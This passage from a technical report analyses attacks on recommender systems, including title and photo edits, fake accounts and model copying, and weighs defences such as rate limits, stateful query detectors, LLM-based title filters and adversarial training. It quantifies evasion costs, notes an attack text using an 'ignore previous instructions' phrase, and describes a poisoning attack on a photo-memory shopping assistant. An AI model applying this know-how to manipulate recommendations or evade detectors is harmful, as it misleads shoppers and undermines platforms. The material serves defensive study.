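This evidence is unusually direct because nearly every other promotion attack has been tried only on stored data or in simulations. The gains were modest, however. Yang and colleagues avoided popular videos, so the YouTube videos whose lists showed the target had only about 600,000 views in total, or at most about 3,000 each on average. Lists took one to two days to change, so the attacker could learn from at most about 20 updates in three weeks.

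The attack needed few reads but a great deal of false activity, which a platform could look for instead of queries. The results are also old. Google had already described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube when the paper came out, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it.

### What queries add

The value of querying varies enormously between recommenders. These comparisons each use one victim, or the same set of product lists, with and without feedback:

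| Victim and goal | Gain without queries | Gain with queries | Share available without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained RecFormer, beauty titles | +27% | +365% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned RecFormer, beauty titles | −18% | +212% | None |
| TALLRec, beauty titles | +5 points, by transfer | +12 points | 45% |
| PinSage, fake purchases of music | +9 points | +26 points | 34% |
| PinSage, fake purchases of books | +67 points | +74 points | 90% |
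| Short lists, target moved to first place | 22% of targets | 24% of targets | About 90% |

Queries help most when an attack depends on quirks of one model, such as RecFormer's response to a misspelled brand name. A seller couldn't learn which misspelling to use from any public source. Queries help less when general knowledge can already guide the attack, as when a language model writes a persuasive description or a knowledge graph links similar books. A query limit can reduce an attack's gain by at most the difference between the two columns of gains, which is small for books and short lists.

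Attackers also use queries to check whether an edit has worked, and this can take a surprisingly large number of them. The chatbot rewrite raised the average beauty product's exposure on pre-trained RecFormer from 0.458% to 0.583%. A seller would need to read the lists of about 52,000 mock shoppers before the edit and another 52,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small at the 5% significance level. Reading the same shoppers' lists both times could reduce the number. By comparison, DeepWordBug's whole search on the same data took about 105,000 reads and raised exposure to 2.1%.

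## How rate limits would constrain an attack

A rate limit caps how many requests or changes an account may make in a given time. On beauty products, DeepWordBug's search took 47 queries per item, nearly all of them new titles. Each query read the lists of about 2,236 shoppers, for a total of about 105,000 reads per item. A cap of 1,000 reads a day per account would hardly delay the search, because it reads each shopper's list only 47 times. A cap of one title change a day would stretch it to almost seven weeks.

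### How limits work

Amazon uses a method called a token bucket to limit requests from the software that sellers use to manage their listings. Each request uses up one token, and the bucket gains tokens at a fixed rate until it is full. In the example in Amazon's *Usage Plans and Rate Limits*, the bucket holds two tokens and gains one a second. If the software sends three requests within a fraction of a second, the first two succeed and the third returns an error. A bucket that holds $b$ tokens and gains $\rho$ a day allows at most

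$$N(t) = b + \rho t$$

requests in $t$ days. The size of the bucket matters for short bursts of activity, and the refill rate matters for long searches.

A daily quota is simpler. The platform counts requests and resets the count at a fixed time each day. Google says the YouTube Data API quota resets at midnight Pacific Time.

The platform also has to decide which requests to count together. Amazon counts most requests separately for each pair of a seller and a piece of software, so a firm whose software serves 40 sellers has 40 separate limits. A second limit applies to the software as a whole. Amazon's *Listings Items API Rate Limits* sets it at 100 changes to product details a second, so the software would exceed it if all 40 sellers changed titles at their maximum of five a second, or 200 in total. A shop could also count reads per device or per internet address. Counting per address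 puts one person's several accounts under a single limit, but it does the same to everyone who shares an office connection.

Limits on reads, edits, new accounts and behaviour slow different attacks. The caps in this table are assumptions:

| Limit on | Assumed cap | Effect on a published attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 1,000 a day per account | Copying a recommender with 250,000 reads takes one account 250 days |
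| Edits | One title change a day per listing | DeepWordBug's search on a beauty product takes about 47 days |
| New accounts | One a day per device | KGAttack's 50 spies and 75 fake customers take one device 125 days |
| Injected behaviour | 20 ratings a day per account | CopyAttack's histories, at 695 films each, take 35 days |

The cap on behaviour would not constrain KGAttack, because each of its fake customers has at most 16 items in the film data and could get through them in a day.

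### A model of attack time

Suppose an attack needs $Q$ reads from $A$ accounts, and each account may make $r$ reads a day. It also needs $E$ edits, which have to follow one another because a listing has only one title and one main photo at a time. If $d$ is the number of days from one edit to the next, then

$$T_{\text{reads}} = \frac{Q}{A\,r}, \qquad T_{\text{edits}} = E\,d$$

The value of $d$ is the gap that the edit limit imposes or the time an edit takes to show up in recommendations, whichever is longer. If the seller can read lists while waiting to make the next edit, the attack takes as long as the total reading time or the total waiting time, whichever is longer. If each round of reading has to finish before the next wait begins, the attack takes the sum of the two, which is at most twice the longer one.

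The following cases assume that a shop allows each account 1,000 reads a day and each listing either one edit an hour or one edit a day. The query counts come from the experiments on each attack.

| Attack | Reads and accounts | Time for reads | Edits | At one edit an hour | At one edit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a title | 10,000 reads, 100 accounts | 0.1 days | 100 | 4 days | 100 days |
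| Search for a photo | 512 reads, 1 account | 0.5 days | 512 | 21 days | 512 days |
| Copy the recommender | 250,000 reads, 100 accounts | 2.5 days | 0 | No delay | No delay |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on RecFormer, the synonym attack TextFooler tested about 100 titles per item. The table assumes that the seller checks each title with 100 mock shoppers. Using more shoppers would give a clearer signal without lengthening the search, because each new account has its own quota. Even with about 3,560 mock shoppers, as in the original experiment on sports goods, each account would make only 100 reads, one per title.

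The 512 photos come from one setting of Cohen and colleagues' attack on a single known person. Reads could also slow this attack if the seller had to page through a long ranking. At 40 page requests for each photo, the search would take 20,480 requests, or about 20 days for one account. That is almost as long as the edits would take at one an hour. At one edit a day, the edits would take 25 times as long as the reads.

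Copying the recommender requires no edits, so a limit on edits can't slow it. A limit on reads could, but to make an attacker with 100 accounts take a year, the shop would have to limit each account to about seven reads a day. A person shopping for a tent could use those up in a few minutes.

An attacker can also choose a method that suits the limit, such as DeepWordBug instead of BertAttack for titles, or the 240-edit setting of Cohen and colleagues' attack instead of the 512-edit setting for photos. A platform estimating the delay its limit causes should therefore use the method that needs the fewest edits.

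Even if the attack takes 100 days, the seller still ends up with a title that places the product higher, unless the recommender has changed in the meantime. The delay hurts the seller most when the product sells for only a short season.

### What an edit limit misses

An edit limit works against attackers who have to test each version on the live listing. Many do not:

| Attack | Edits | Minimum time at one edit a day | Other limits that would slow it |
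|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on titles | About 100 | 100 days | New accounts, if it needs many mock shoppers |
| Photo attack on one person | 512 | 512 days | Reads, if the ranking is long |
| TAP, testing passages on the live listing | 37 | 37 days | None, as it needs only 74 reads |
| TAP, testing passages elsewhere | 1 | 1 day | None, as it needs only 74 reads |
| Copying the recommender, then injecting fake accounts | 0 | No delay | Reads, new accounts, behaviour |
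| KGAttack's fake purchases | 0 | No delay | New accounts, and the wait for retraining |
| Title designed on another model | 1 | 1 day | None |

A rate limit can still help if it forces a seller to replace a search with a weaker attack. On TALLRec, for example, switching from TextFooler's search to a title designed on a related recommender would cut the gain for beauty products from about 12 percentage points to 5.

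### Limits that platforms publish

Large platforms publish limits for sellers' and creators' software, and these are far looser than one edit an hour. Amazon allows five listing changes a second for each seller on each application, with a burst limit of five. eBay's *Inventory API (1.16.0)* allows 250 revisions of a listing per calendar day. YouTube gives each software project 10,000 quota units a day for most tasks. Changing a video's title or thumbnail uses 50 units, so a project that did nothing else could make 200 changes a day.

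| Platform | Limit | 100 title changes | 512 image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 a second | 19 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| eBay | 250 a day per listing | Same day | Third day |
| YouTube | 200 a day per project | Same day | Third day |

These times cover only the requests. An edit can't help an attacker until the recommender uses it, which may take much longer. When Yang, Gong and Cai tested fake co-visits on live services in 2017, recommendation lists took one to two days to change. If a new title took as long to have an effect, testing 100 titles one after another would take 100 to 200 days on any of these platforms, and this delay would constrain an attack far more than the published rate limits.

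Platforms set these limits mainly to manage demand. Amazon describes its own as a way to keep the service reliable. Google says in *YouTube Data API* that its limits are meant to stop software from degrading the service or limiting other users' access, and it requires an audit before granting a larger quota. A limit can serve these purposes and still leave plenty of room for a search of 100 titles.

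YouTube's limit on searches is much stricter. A project can make 100 a day, and each further page of results counts as another search. At that rate, 250,000 searches would take nearly seven years. But this quota covers requests from software, whereas viewers see their recommendations on the website and in the app.

For some requests, Amazon adjusts each seller's limit to the size and type of the business. The limit does not depend on past requests, so a seller cannot raise it by sending more of them. Amazon introduced these variable limits because a single limit was too high in some situations and too low in others. A shop could limit title changes in a similar way, giving new sellers a small allowance and raising it as their real sales grow, because it is much harder to fake a large business than to send many requests.

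### A test on a live image search

The attack times above are calculated, because the experiments behind the three cases used stored data and models that the researchers ran themselves. Zhou and colleagues faced a real limit when they tested their attack on JD SnapShop, an image search from the Chinese retailer JD that returns 50 products for each photo. Free users could make 500 queries a day.

Zhou and colleagues tested a query-based attack on a live shopping service with a daily quota, though the attack alters a shopper's search photo rather than promoting an item in a recommender. In one demonstration, they kept the first product in place and reversed the order of the next four by changing each colour value in the photo by at most one level on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack used 200 queries and took about 170 seconds, mostly because the network connection was slow. The service also returned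 similarity scores, which the researchers ignored to make the test harder.

The next tests allowed only 100 queries per attempt, to make more attempts possible, and used random photos and random target orders. A second live test used Bing Visual Search and allowed changes of up to eight levels. The table converts the average scores into the share of product pairs in the desired order. An unaltered photo would average 50%.

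| Service | Products to reorder | Attempts | Pairs in the desired order |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD SnapShop | 10 | 200 | 59% |
| JD SnapShop | 25 | 153 | 52% |
| Bing Visual Search | 5 | 105 | 73% |
| Bing Visual Search | 10 | 95 | 58% |
| Bing Visual Search | 25 | 93 | 50% |

With 100 queries, the attack had a clear effect on small groups of products and almost none on groups of 25. Results varied widely between attempts. For ten products on JD SnapShop, the best attempt put 91% of pairs in the desired order and the worst put 24%. The attack also had no effect on some photos, such as one of a machine learning textbook, because many of the matching products had identical scores.

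JD's limit restricted the researchers much more than it would restrict an attacker, who needs only one success rather than the hundreds of attempts needed for a reliable average. The demonstration used less than half of one day's quota. The 200 attempts with ten products used up to 20,000 queries, or 40 days of quota for one free user, and Zhou and colleagues say the limit is why they ran so few tests.

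### The price of extra accounts

An attacker who finds a read limit too slow can pay for more accounts. Making $Q$ reads in $T$ days takes $Q/(rT)$ accounts, so if each one costs $c$ to create and maintain, the bill is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{c\,Q}{r\,T}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an account costs $1. Copying the recommender in 2.5 days then takes 100 accounts and costs $100. If the shop cuts the read limit from 1,000 to 100 a day, the attacker can pay $1,000 to finish in the same time or pay $100 and wait 25 days. A business that promotes products for 100 clients could split the $1,000 among them at $10 each.

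The formula also has a weakness from the platform's point of view. A patient attacker with a single account could finish the copy in 250 days for $1. This changes if the platform finds and closes fake accounts. If it closes a share $q$ of them each day, an account lasts $1/q$ days on average and makes $r/q$ reads. The attack then needs about

$$\frac{Q\,q}{r}$$

accounts in total, however long the attacker is willing to wait. With 10% closed each day, the copy takes about 25 accounts at 1,000 reads a day, or 250 accounts at 100 reads a day. A tenfold cut in the read limit raises the price as much as a tenfold rise in the rate of closures would.

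A platform can also raise $c$ directly, for example by asking new customers to verify a phone number. An honest shopper does this once, but an attacker has to do it for every account. If the check raised the price of an account to $10, KGAttack's 125 accounts would cost $1,250, even though a read limit would not affect them. Agent4SR's 50,000 fake users, on a platform with a million real ones, would cost $500,000.

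Extra shopper accounts do not help with edits, because the listing has only one title at a time. An attacker can therefore spend money to get around a read limit more easily than an edit limit.

### Sellers and shoppers

Honest sellers and creators also test titles and images, but they need far fewer versions than an attacker does. Amazon's *Manage Your Experiments* compares a listing's current content with one new version, and Amazon recommends running each test for 8 to 10 weeks. At eight weeks per test, a seller could try about six new versions a year. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* compares up to three versions at once for up to two weeks. A limit of one edit a day would not interfere with either test, and on YouTube, manually changing the title or thumbnail already stops the test.

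These tools would be a slow way to carry out a title attack because they measure how customers respond, which takes time and many customers. If each test took two weeks, a YouTube creator who kept the winner and added two new titles each time would need 50 tests, or almost two years, to try 100 titles.

A strict edit limit would cause more trouble for a seller who has made a mistake. If the reading lamp's title gives the wrong voltage, the seller shouldn't have to wait until the next day to correct it. A token bucket can allow quick corrections. Suppose each listing starts with ten title or photo changes and gains one more each week. The seller could fix several mistakes in an afternoon, but testing 100 titles would take 90 weeks, and testing 512 photos would take nearly ten years. Some short searches would still fit within the limit, such as the one that may have found "Little ePople" in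 about ten queries.

A limit on changes to wording and photos can exempt price and stock, which change more often than titles. Amazon's limits already separate product details from price and inventory. A shop could also show customers every correction immediately but pass it to the recommender a day later. This would slow an attacker's search without leaving false information on the page. However, a seller who updated a title for a sudden heatwave would lose a day of better recommendations.

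The inconvenience to shoppers depends mostly on how low the read limit is. Few people would notice a cap of 1,000 recommendation lists a day, but many would notice a cap of seven. Checks on new accounts affect every new customer, including people who have no phone number to verify or do not want to share one.

### Outside auditors

Researchers who look for manipulation from outside need reads and mock accounts for the same reason attackers do. Researchers often need more than attackers, as Zhou and colleagues' test shows, so a rate limit that makes an attack harder can make an independent audit impossible.

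The EU's Digital Services Act protects some of this research. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms, which at least 10% of the EU population visits each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists AliExpress, Temu, Shein and Zalando among them. Amazon lost a court challenge to its designation as a very large platform and has appealed. These platforms must give researchers access to data and offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. An auditor should need far fewer mock accounts to check that option, because its lists do not depend on each user's history.

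Researchers have two routes to data under Article 40 of the Act. The first, in paragraph 12, covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform. Platforms must provide it without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. Researchers at non-profit organisations can qualify, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). The second route is for researchers whom the authorities have vetted under procedures in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Personalised recommendations may not count as publicly accessible, since only the account holder sees them, so auditing them may require the second route.

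On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act, including limiting researchers too tightly. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that X's terms of service banned the independent collection of public data, for example by scraping. The Commission also objected to overly low quotas for approved researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with its transparency and researcher-access duties and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

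A platform can keep a low limit for ordinary accounts and give approved researchers a higher one. YouTube offers participants in its researcher programme as much public data quota as their research requires. It requires researchers to apply and be accepted, even if they have already requested a larger academic quota through another form.

Approval could let a platform identify auditors' accounts and show them cleaner recommendations. The auditors could detect this only by comparing the results with those shown to accounts the platform does not know are theirs, and those accounts would be subject to the ordinary limits. The access duty also applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so someone who suspects manipulation at a smaller shop may have no more reads than any other customer.

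## Detecting probes and making each query less useful

A rate limit slows honest sellers as well as attackers. If a platform could recognise an attacker's queries, it could block only those. Researchers have studied such detection mainly for image classifiers, where most attacks are recognisable because each query is a slight variation on an earlier one.

### Remembering past queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed recording every image that an account submits. A neural network $E$ converts each image into 256 numbers, and its training places rotated, shifted or brightened copies of a picture close to the original. When a new image $x$ arrives, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier images from that account and averages their distances:

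$$d(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\lVert E(x) - E(x_j)\rVert_2$$

If $d(x)$ falls below a threshold, the system flags the query and the platform closes the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary images would trigger a flag 0.1% of the time.

The two tested attacks still succeeded every time. One needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 flags, and the other needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. The attacker loses an account with each flag, so at $10 an account, the cheaper attack would cost $2,880. Accounts lasted about 51 queries in both attacks because the system needs 50 earlier images before it can flag anything.

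*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) pools the queries from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. It compares each new image with earlier ones, and to do this quickly it reduces every image to a fingerprint. It first rounds the pixel values to a few coarse levels, which hides tiny changes. It then slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the pixels and converts each window into a code number. The conversion includes a secret random value called a salt, so outsiders cannot predict the codes. The 50 highest codes form the fingerprint, and Blacklight rejects any image that shares more than 25 of them with an earlier image.

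Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classification tasks. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although one slow method took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight clears its memory once a day, but an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset would still need about three years.

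Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% in tests on collections of distinct pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) added 2,000 camera stills to 5,000 ordinary images. The rate rose to 31% on small images and 42% on larger ones, mostly because of the stills. When they tuned Blacklight to avoid false positives, it detected only 67% of attack queries on the small images and 54% on the larger ones.

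Their own detector adds a second check. An attacker uses earlier answers to choose later queries, so the classifier's confidence tends to drift during an attack, whereas it should show no such pattern across innocent stills. The detector takes runs of at least 15 similar images and applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether values in a series are related to the ones before them. In its simplest form, for $n$ values, the statistic is

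$$Q = \frac{n(n+2)}{n-1}\,\rho_1^2$$

where $\rho_1$ is the correlation between each value and the next. With this check, the detector caught essentially all the attack queries, with average false positive rates of 0% on small images and 6% on larger ones. It was slower than Blacklight, taking up to 20 queries on small images and 45 on larger ones.

A shop could apply the same test to scores it calculates but never displays. The earlier 11-query search for a better lamp title produced scores between 0.30 and 0.54, with $\rho_1$ of about 0.36. This gives $Q \approx 1.9$ and a p-value of about 0.17, far above the cut-off of 0.025 that Lee and colleagues use, so the search would finish before it left enough evidence for the test to flag it.

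In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues adapted attacks to four stateful defences, including Blacklight, and raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstands this kind of adaptive attack. A platform can also make a detector stricter, but *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) argues that stateful defences can't detect more attacks without raising more false alarms.

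### What carries over to a shop

Every title edit belongs to a known listing, so a shop can look for attackers who are testing titles by reading each listing's history. This gives it an advantage over the operator of an image classifier, who has to look for related queries among millions.

An attacker and a seller who fixes typos both submit near-duplicates, so similarity alone would not separate them. Counting near-duplicates may not help either, because a detector that needs 50 earlier queries would miss the average DeepWordBug search on sports goods, which takes 38.6 queries.

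A product title contains less data to fingerprint than a photo. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values. The title "Foldable bedside reading lamp" contains only three overlapping pairs of words, and replacing "bedside" changes two of them. Li and colleagues leave text to future work, although similar fingerprints were already used to detect plagiarism and spam.

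A more specific sign would be words being removed and restored one at a time, which is how these searches rank them. An honest seller has little reason to publish an incomplete phrase such as "Foldable bedside reading" for a day.

Image uploads are the closest match to the original problem. Cohen and colleagues' photo attack uploads between 16 and 64 nearly identical photos at every step, which few honest sellers would do. But product photos would cause some false matches, because many have plain backgrounds and several sellers may use the same manufacturer's picture. Lee and colleagues attribute some of their false alarms to overlapping backgrounds. A shop could avoid most false matches by comparing each photo only with earlier ones on the same listing.

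Synthetic browsing histories are the hardest queries to flag. An attacker who copies a recommender with Yue and colleagues' method adds one item to the history at a time, so consecutive queries are almost identical. A real shopper's successive histories are also almost identical, so a near-duplicate detector would flag every real shopper too.

This attacker also loses less by disguising the queries. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding more noise to the images to make them look different tended to ruin the attack. Realistic browsing histories can help hide an attack, and they generally gave Yue and colleagues better copies of the recommender than random histories did. A platform can still look for large numbers of new accounts that browse constantly and never buy, but a patient attacker can spread the queries out over time.

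### Less informative answers

A platform can also reduce what an attacker learns from each answer. The simplest step is to hide scores. Li and colleagues' measurements, taken with no defence in place, show how much this slowed the fastest attacks on image classifiers:

| Images | Median queries, scores visible | Median queries, only the top label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Small photos | 760 | 957 |
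| Traffic signs | 2,994 | 3,968 |
| Larger photos | 3,066 | 12,625 |

The two attacks use different measures for the size of a change, so the comparison is rough. On handwritten digits, only the label-only attack finished within 100,000 queries in most trials. Even so, the differences are far smaller than the 230-fold gap Ilyas and colleagues found in 2018, which suggests better methods have made hiding scores less useful.

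In attacks on recommenders, a full ranking can replace scores almost entirely, as it did in Cohen and colleagues' photo attack. Hiding scores doesn't make the recommendations worse, but most shops already hide them.

Shorter lists withhold more information from the attacker, and they considerably weakened Zhou and colleagues' image-search attack. Zhu and colleagues varied the list length from 10 to 100 and found that longer lists generally helped the attacker copy the recommender. The drawback of shorter lists is that shoppers who scroll see fewer suggestions.

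Zhu and colleagues also tested replacing between 5 and 25 items in each 50-item list with random choices from the 100 most popular items, so up to half the list was no longer personalized. As the number of replacements grew, the copies agreed less with the original, but the original's recommendations also got worse.

The fall in agreement overstates the protection. Agreement also fell for copies the attacker built without any queries. The random items could not have affected how those copies were built, and only made the original's lists harder to match. An attacker promoting a lamp needs to know how the recommender ranks lamps, not which best-sellers the shop will insert at random.

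If the shop draws new random items for every request, the attacker can average them out. When a single read has a standard error of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent reads has an error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Doubling the noise means an attacker needs four times as many reads to average it out, but reads are usually the easiest part of an attack. A shop could make averaging harder by keeping the same random choices for each account all day. Reloading the page would then reveal nothing new, and the attacker would need more accounts or more days.

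Delayed updates make edits take effect later, and a variable delay also makes it harder to tell which edit caused a change. Suppose the shop passes each new title to the recommender after one, two or three days, chosen at random, and the seller changes the title daily. If the lamp rises on Thursday, the cause could be Monday's, Tuesday's or Wednesday's title. To be sure which title caused the rise, the seller has to keep each one for three days, so testing 38 titles takes 114 days instead of 38. Such a delay would hardly be practical for a news site, whose items date quickly.

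None of these measures protects information that the attacker gets elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues first built copies from 10% of the training data alone, then added the victim's recommendation lists for the same users. This table averages their results over three recommenders:

| Data | Agreement with leaked data only | Agreement with recommendation lists added |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.38 | 0.39 |
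| Groceries | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Games | 0.55 | 0.72 |

For films, the attacker would have done almost as well if the platform had returned no lists at all.

### Filters on item text

A platform can check a title before the recommender uses it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct spelling, grammar and odd word substitutions in the titles they had attacked. The table shows how much of each attack's gain in exposure on RecFormer this removed:

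| Attack | Queries per item, sports | Gain removed, sports | Gain removed, beauty | Gain removed, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 38.6 | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| PuncAttack | 52.6 | 86% | 88% | 77% |
| TextFooler | 87.5 | 3% | 35% | 20% |
| BertAttack | 141.7 | 28% | 29% | 24% |

On sports goods, correction cut the exposure of DeepWordBug's titles from 1.488% to 0.349%, close to the original 0.282%. The exposure of TextFooler's titles fell only from 1.547% to 1.510%. Correction therefore mainly stops the attack that needs fewer queries. A seller who switched from DeepWordBug to TextFooler would reach about the same exposure as before, but would need a little more than twice as many queries.

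The recommender's accuracy barely changed, but this does not show what correction would do to honest titles. A language model might well "correct" an unusual brand name.

Yang and colleagues' detector, GuardAgent, classifies a title as malicious or not instead of rewriting it. A language model first writes a few rules, for example about exaggerated claims. In training, GuardAgent tries to pick out the altered title from each pair of honest and altered titles. After every three mistakes, the language model compares the misclassified titles and revises the rules. To judge a new title, GuardAgent uses the latest rules and three similar examples with known answers.

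Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of honest texts that it flags. Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent and several alternatives on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp:

| Detector | Recall, Amazon | False positives, Amazon | Recall, Yelp | False positives, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
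| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Smaller model trained on labelled titles | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Language model alone | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It is poorly suited to product titles because even unaltered ones are oddly worded. In Zhang and colleagues' sports data, the original titles had an average perplexity of 2,159, while the titles altered by TextFooler averaged 2,071, making them slightly more natural by this measure.

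GuardAgent did worst on word substitutions, especially in Yelp's business names, which vary more than product titles. Spelling correction also handles word substitutions poorly, so TextFooler, which relies on them, would remain a good option for an attacker even if both defenses were used. GuardAgent caught every text from DrunkAgent, an attack it had not been trained on. The published example contains long runs of exclamation marks and an instruction to ignore previous instructions, so these texts may have been easy to spot.

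### When attacks are rare

Yang and colleagues report that 97% of GuardAgent's flags on Amazon were correct. Their accuracy figures imply that the test contained about as many attacks as honest texts. On a real platform, nearly all edits are probably honest, and this changes the result dramatically. If a share $\pi$ of edits are attacks, the detector has recall $R$ and its false positive rate is $F$, the share of flags that are correct is

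$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose sellers make a million edits in a month and 1,000 of them are attacks. At the Amazon rates, GuardAgent would catch 880 attacks and flag 29,970 honest edits, so only about 3% of its flags would be right. At the Yelp rates, about 6% would be right. If a human reviewer took two minutes per flag, reviewing the Amazon flags would take more than 1,000 hours a month.

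A shop could improve this by combining signals, for example by applying GuardAgent only to listings with unusually many title changes. If one edit in ten on those listings was an attack, GuardAgent's flags would be right about 77% of the time. This approach would miss a seller who designs the title elsewhere and publishes it in a single edit.

### Sturdier models

An attack that makes no queries leaves no probes to detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining their detector with adversarial training, which makes the model itself harder to fool. During training, an algorithm looks for the alteration $\delta$ that harms the model's answer most, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the harm:

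$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of alterations the algorithm considers, and $L$ measures the error. The model learns to resist changes inside $\Delta$ but may remain vulnerable to others. For example, a model trained on misspelled titles may still respond to a misleading synonym.

*Visual Inception* compares adversarial training with other defences for a shopping assistant that remembers photos:

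| Defence | Attack success | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | None |
| Adversarial training of photo retrieval | 52.1% | 0.05 seconds per request |
| Cleaning photos with a diffusion model | 45.2% | 0.3 seconds per upload |
| CognitiveGuard | 8.3% | 0.3 seconds per upload, 6.5 seconds per request |

CognitiveGuard cleans each photo and then checks how much it influences the assistant's plans. When the assistant uses a remembered photo, the system repeats the request without it and compares the two plans. If the plans differ too much, the system flags the photo. Running these checks in parallel cuts the delay to 1.8 seconds per request.

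The same experiments define a successful attack partly by a similar removal test, which could make the defence look more effective than it is. However, a simpler measure also improved. The share of sessions in which the assistant recommended what the attacker wanted fell from 85.1% to 9.7%.

A shop could use the same idea for title edits. It can query its own recommender freely, so before accepting an edit it could compare the product's exposure under the old and new titles. DeepWordBug's "Little ePople" title raised the toy's exposure more than sixfold by swapping two letters, and a system could flag a jump that large without analyzing the title's text.

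The corresponding approach for fake accounts is robust aggregation, which limits how much a small group of users can influence what the recommender learns. Suppose that, of nine customers who rated the lamp, one gave it two stars, seven gave it three and one gave it four. If three fake accounts then give it five stars each, the mean rises from 3 to 3.5, but the median stays at 3. With ten fake accounts, the fakes outnumber the customers and the median rises to 5.

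Obscure products are the hardest to protect. In Yue and colleagues' beauty data, a target's false interactions could have outnumbered the average product's genuine ones by more than ten to one. A method that treats the majority of a product's interactions as genuine would accept the false ones.

### Testing a defence

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against attackers who knew everything about it except the salt, and it withstood their attacks. It later failed against a method the researchers had not considered, so passing such a test is necessary but not enough to show that a defense is secure.

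Neither text filter has been tested against attacks designed to get past it. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack titles on an undefended recommender and corrected them afterwards. In a shop that corrected every title, the attacker's feedback would already reflect the corrections, so the search would favour changes that survive them. Yang and colleagues' test titles also came from attacks that did not take GuardAgent into account. The published results for both filters are therefore probably optimistic. CognitiveGuard was tested against attackers who tried to avoid its checks, and the attack's success rate rose from 8.3% to 18.4%.

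A platform can also test against white-box attacks as a worst case. An attacker with exact gradients usually does better than one who estimates them, as Cohen and colleagues found with photos. If a defence stops the black-box attack but not the white-box one, a more efficient black-box attack may soon get past it.

Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight detected at least 89% of every type of attack when 50 queries were left, but only 31% of one type and 48% of another when ten were left. This is a concern for shops, where some title searches may take only about ten queries.

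Results are most useful when they show the effect at several budgets. "No successes within 100,000 queries" states the limit but leaves out smaller effects along the way. For a title filter, a platform could measure a product's exposure after 10, 50 and 200 edits, with and without the filter, and count how many honest edits the filter blocked. The test should let the attacker switch methods at each budget. Otherwise, spelling correction appears to remove 94% of the threat, even though a seller can regain nearly all of the exposure by switching to TextFooler.

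### How much to keep secret

Platforms often keep the details of their recommenders and defences secret, which can delay an attacker. An attacker who doesn't know a detector's threshold has to either use queries to find it or stay well below it. Chen and colleagues suggest closing an account a random number of queries after flagging it, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the flag. The delay may give the platform time to change the threshold.

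Relying on secrecy is riskier, partly because attackers can often do without the hidden information. Zhu and colleagues copied recommenders without knowing their design, and one of the designs they tested made better copies than the others. PUDA found a working substitute for a platform's hidden prompt without querying the platform. Attackers can also learn about a defence from how it responds to queries, as Feng and colleagues' attackers did with detectors.

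How easily a secret can be replaced also matters. Blacklight generates a new salt whenever it clears its memory, so a leaked salt is useful for at most a day. If a shop's security depends on hiding which language model it uses, a single leak could force it to rebuild the recommender.

Secrecy also affects sellers whom a detector flags by mistake. GuardAgent produces a written explanation for each decision, such as the rule that a title broke. If the shop shows these explanations to sellers, honest sellers can fix their titles or appeal, but attackers learn what to avoid. If it keeps them private, in the example with a million edits, the detector would flag nearly 30,000 honest edits a month without the sellers being told why.
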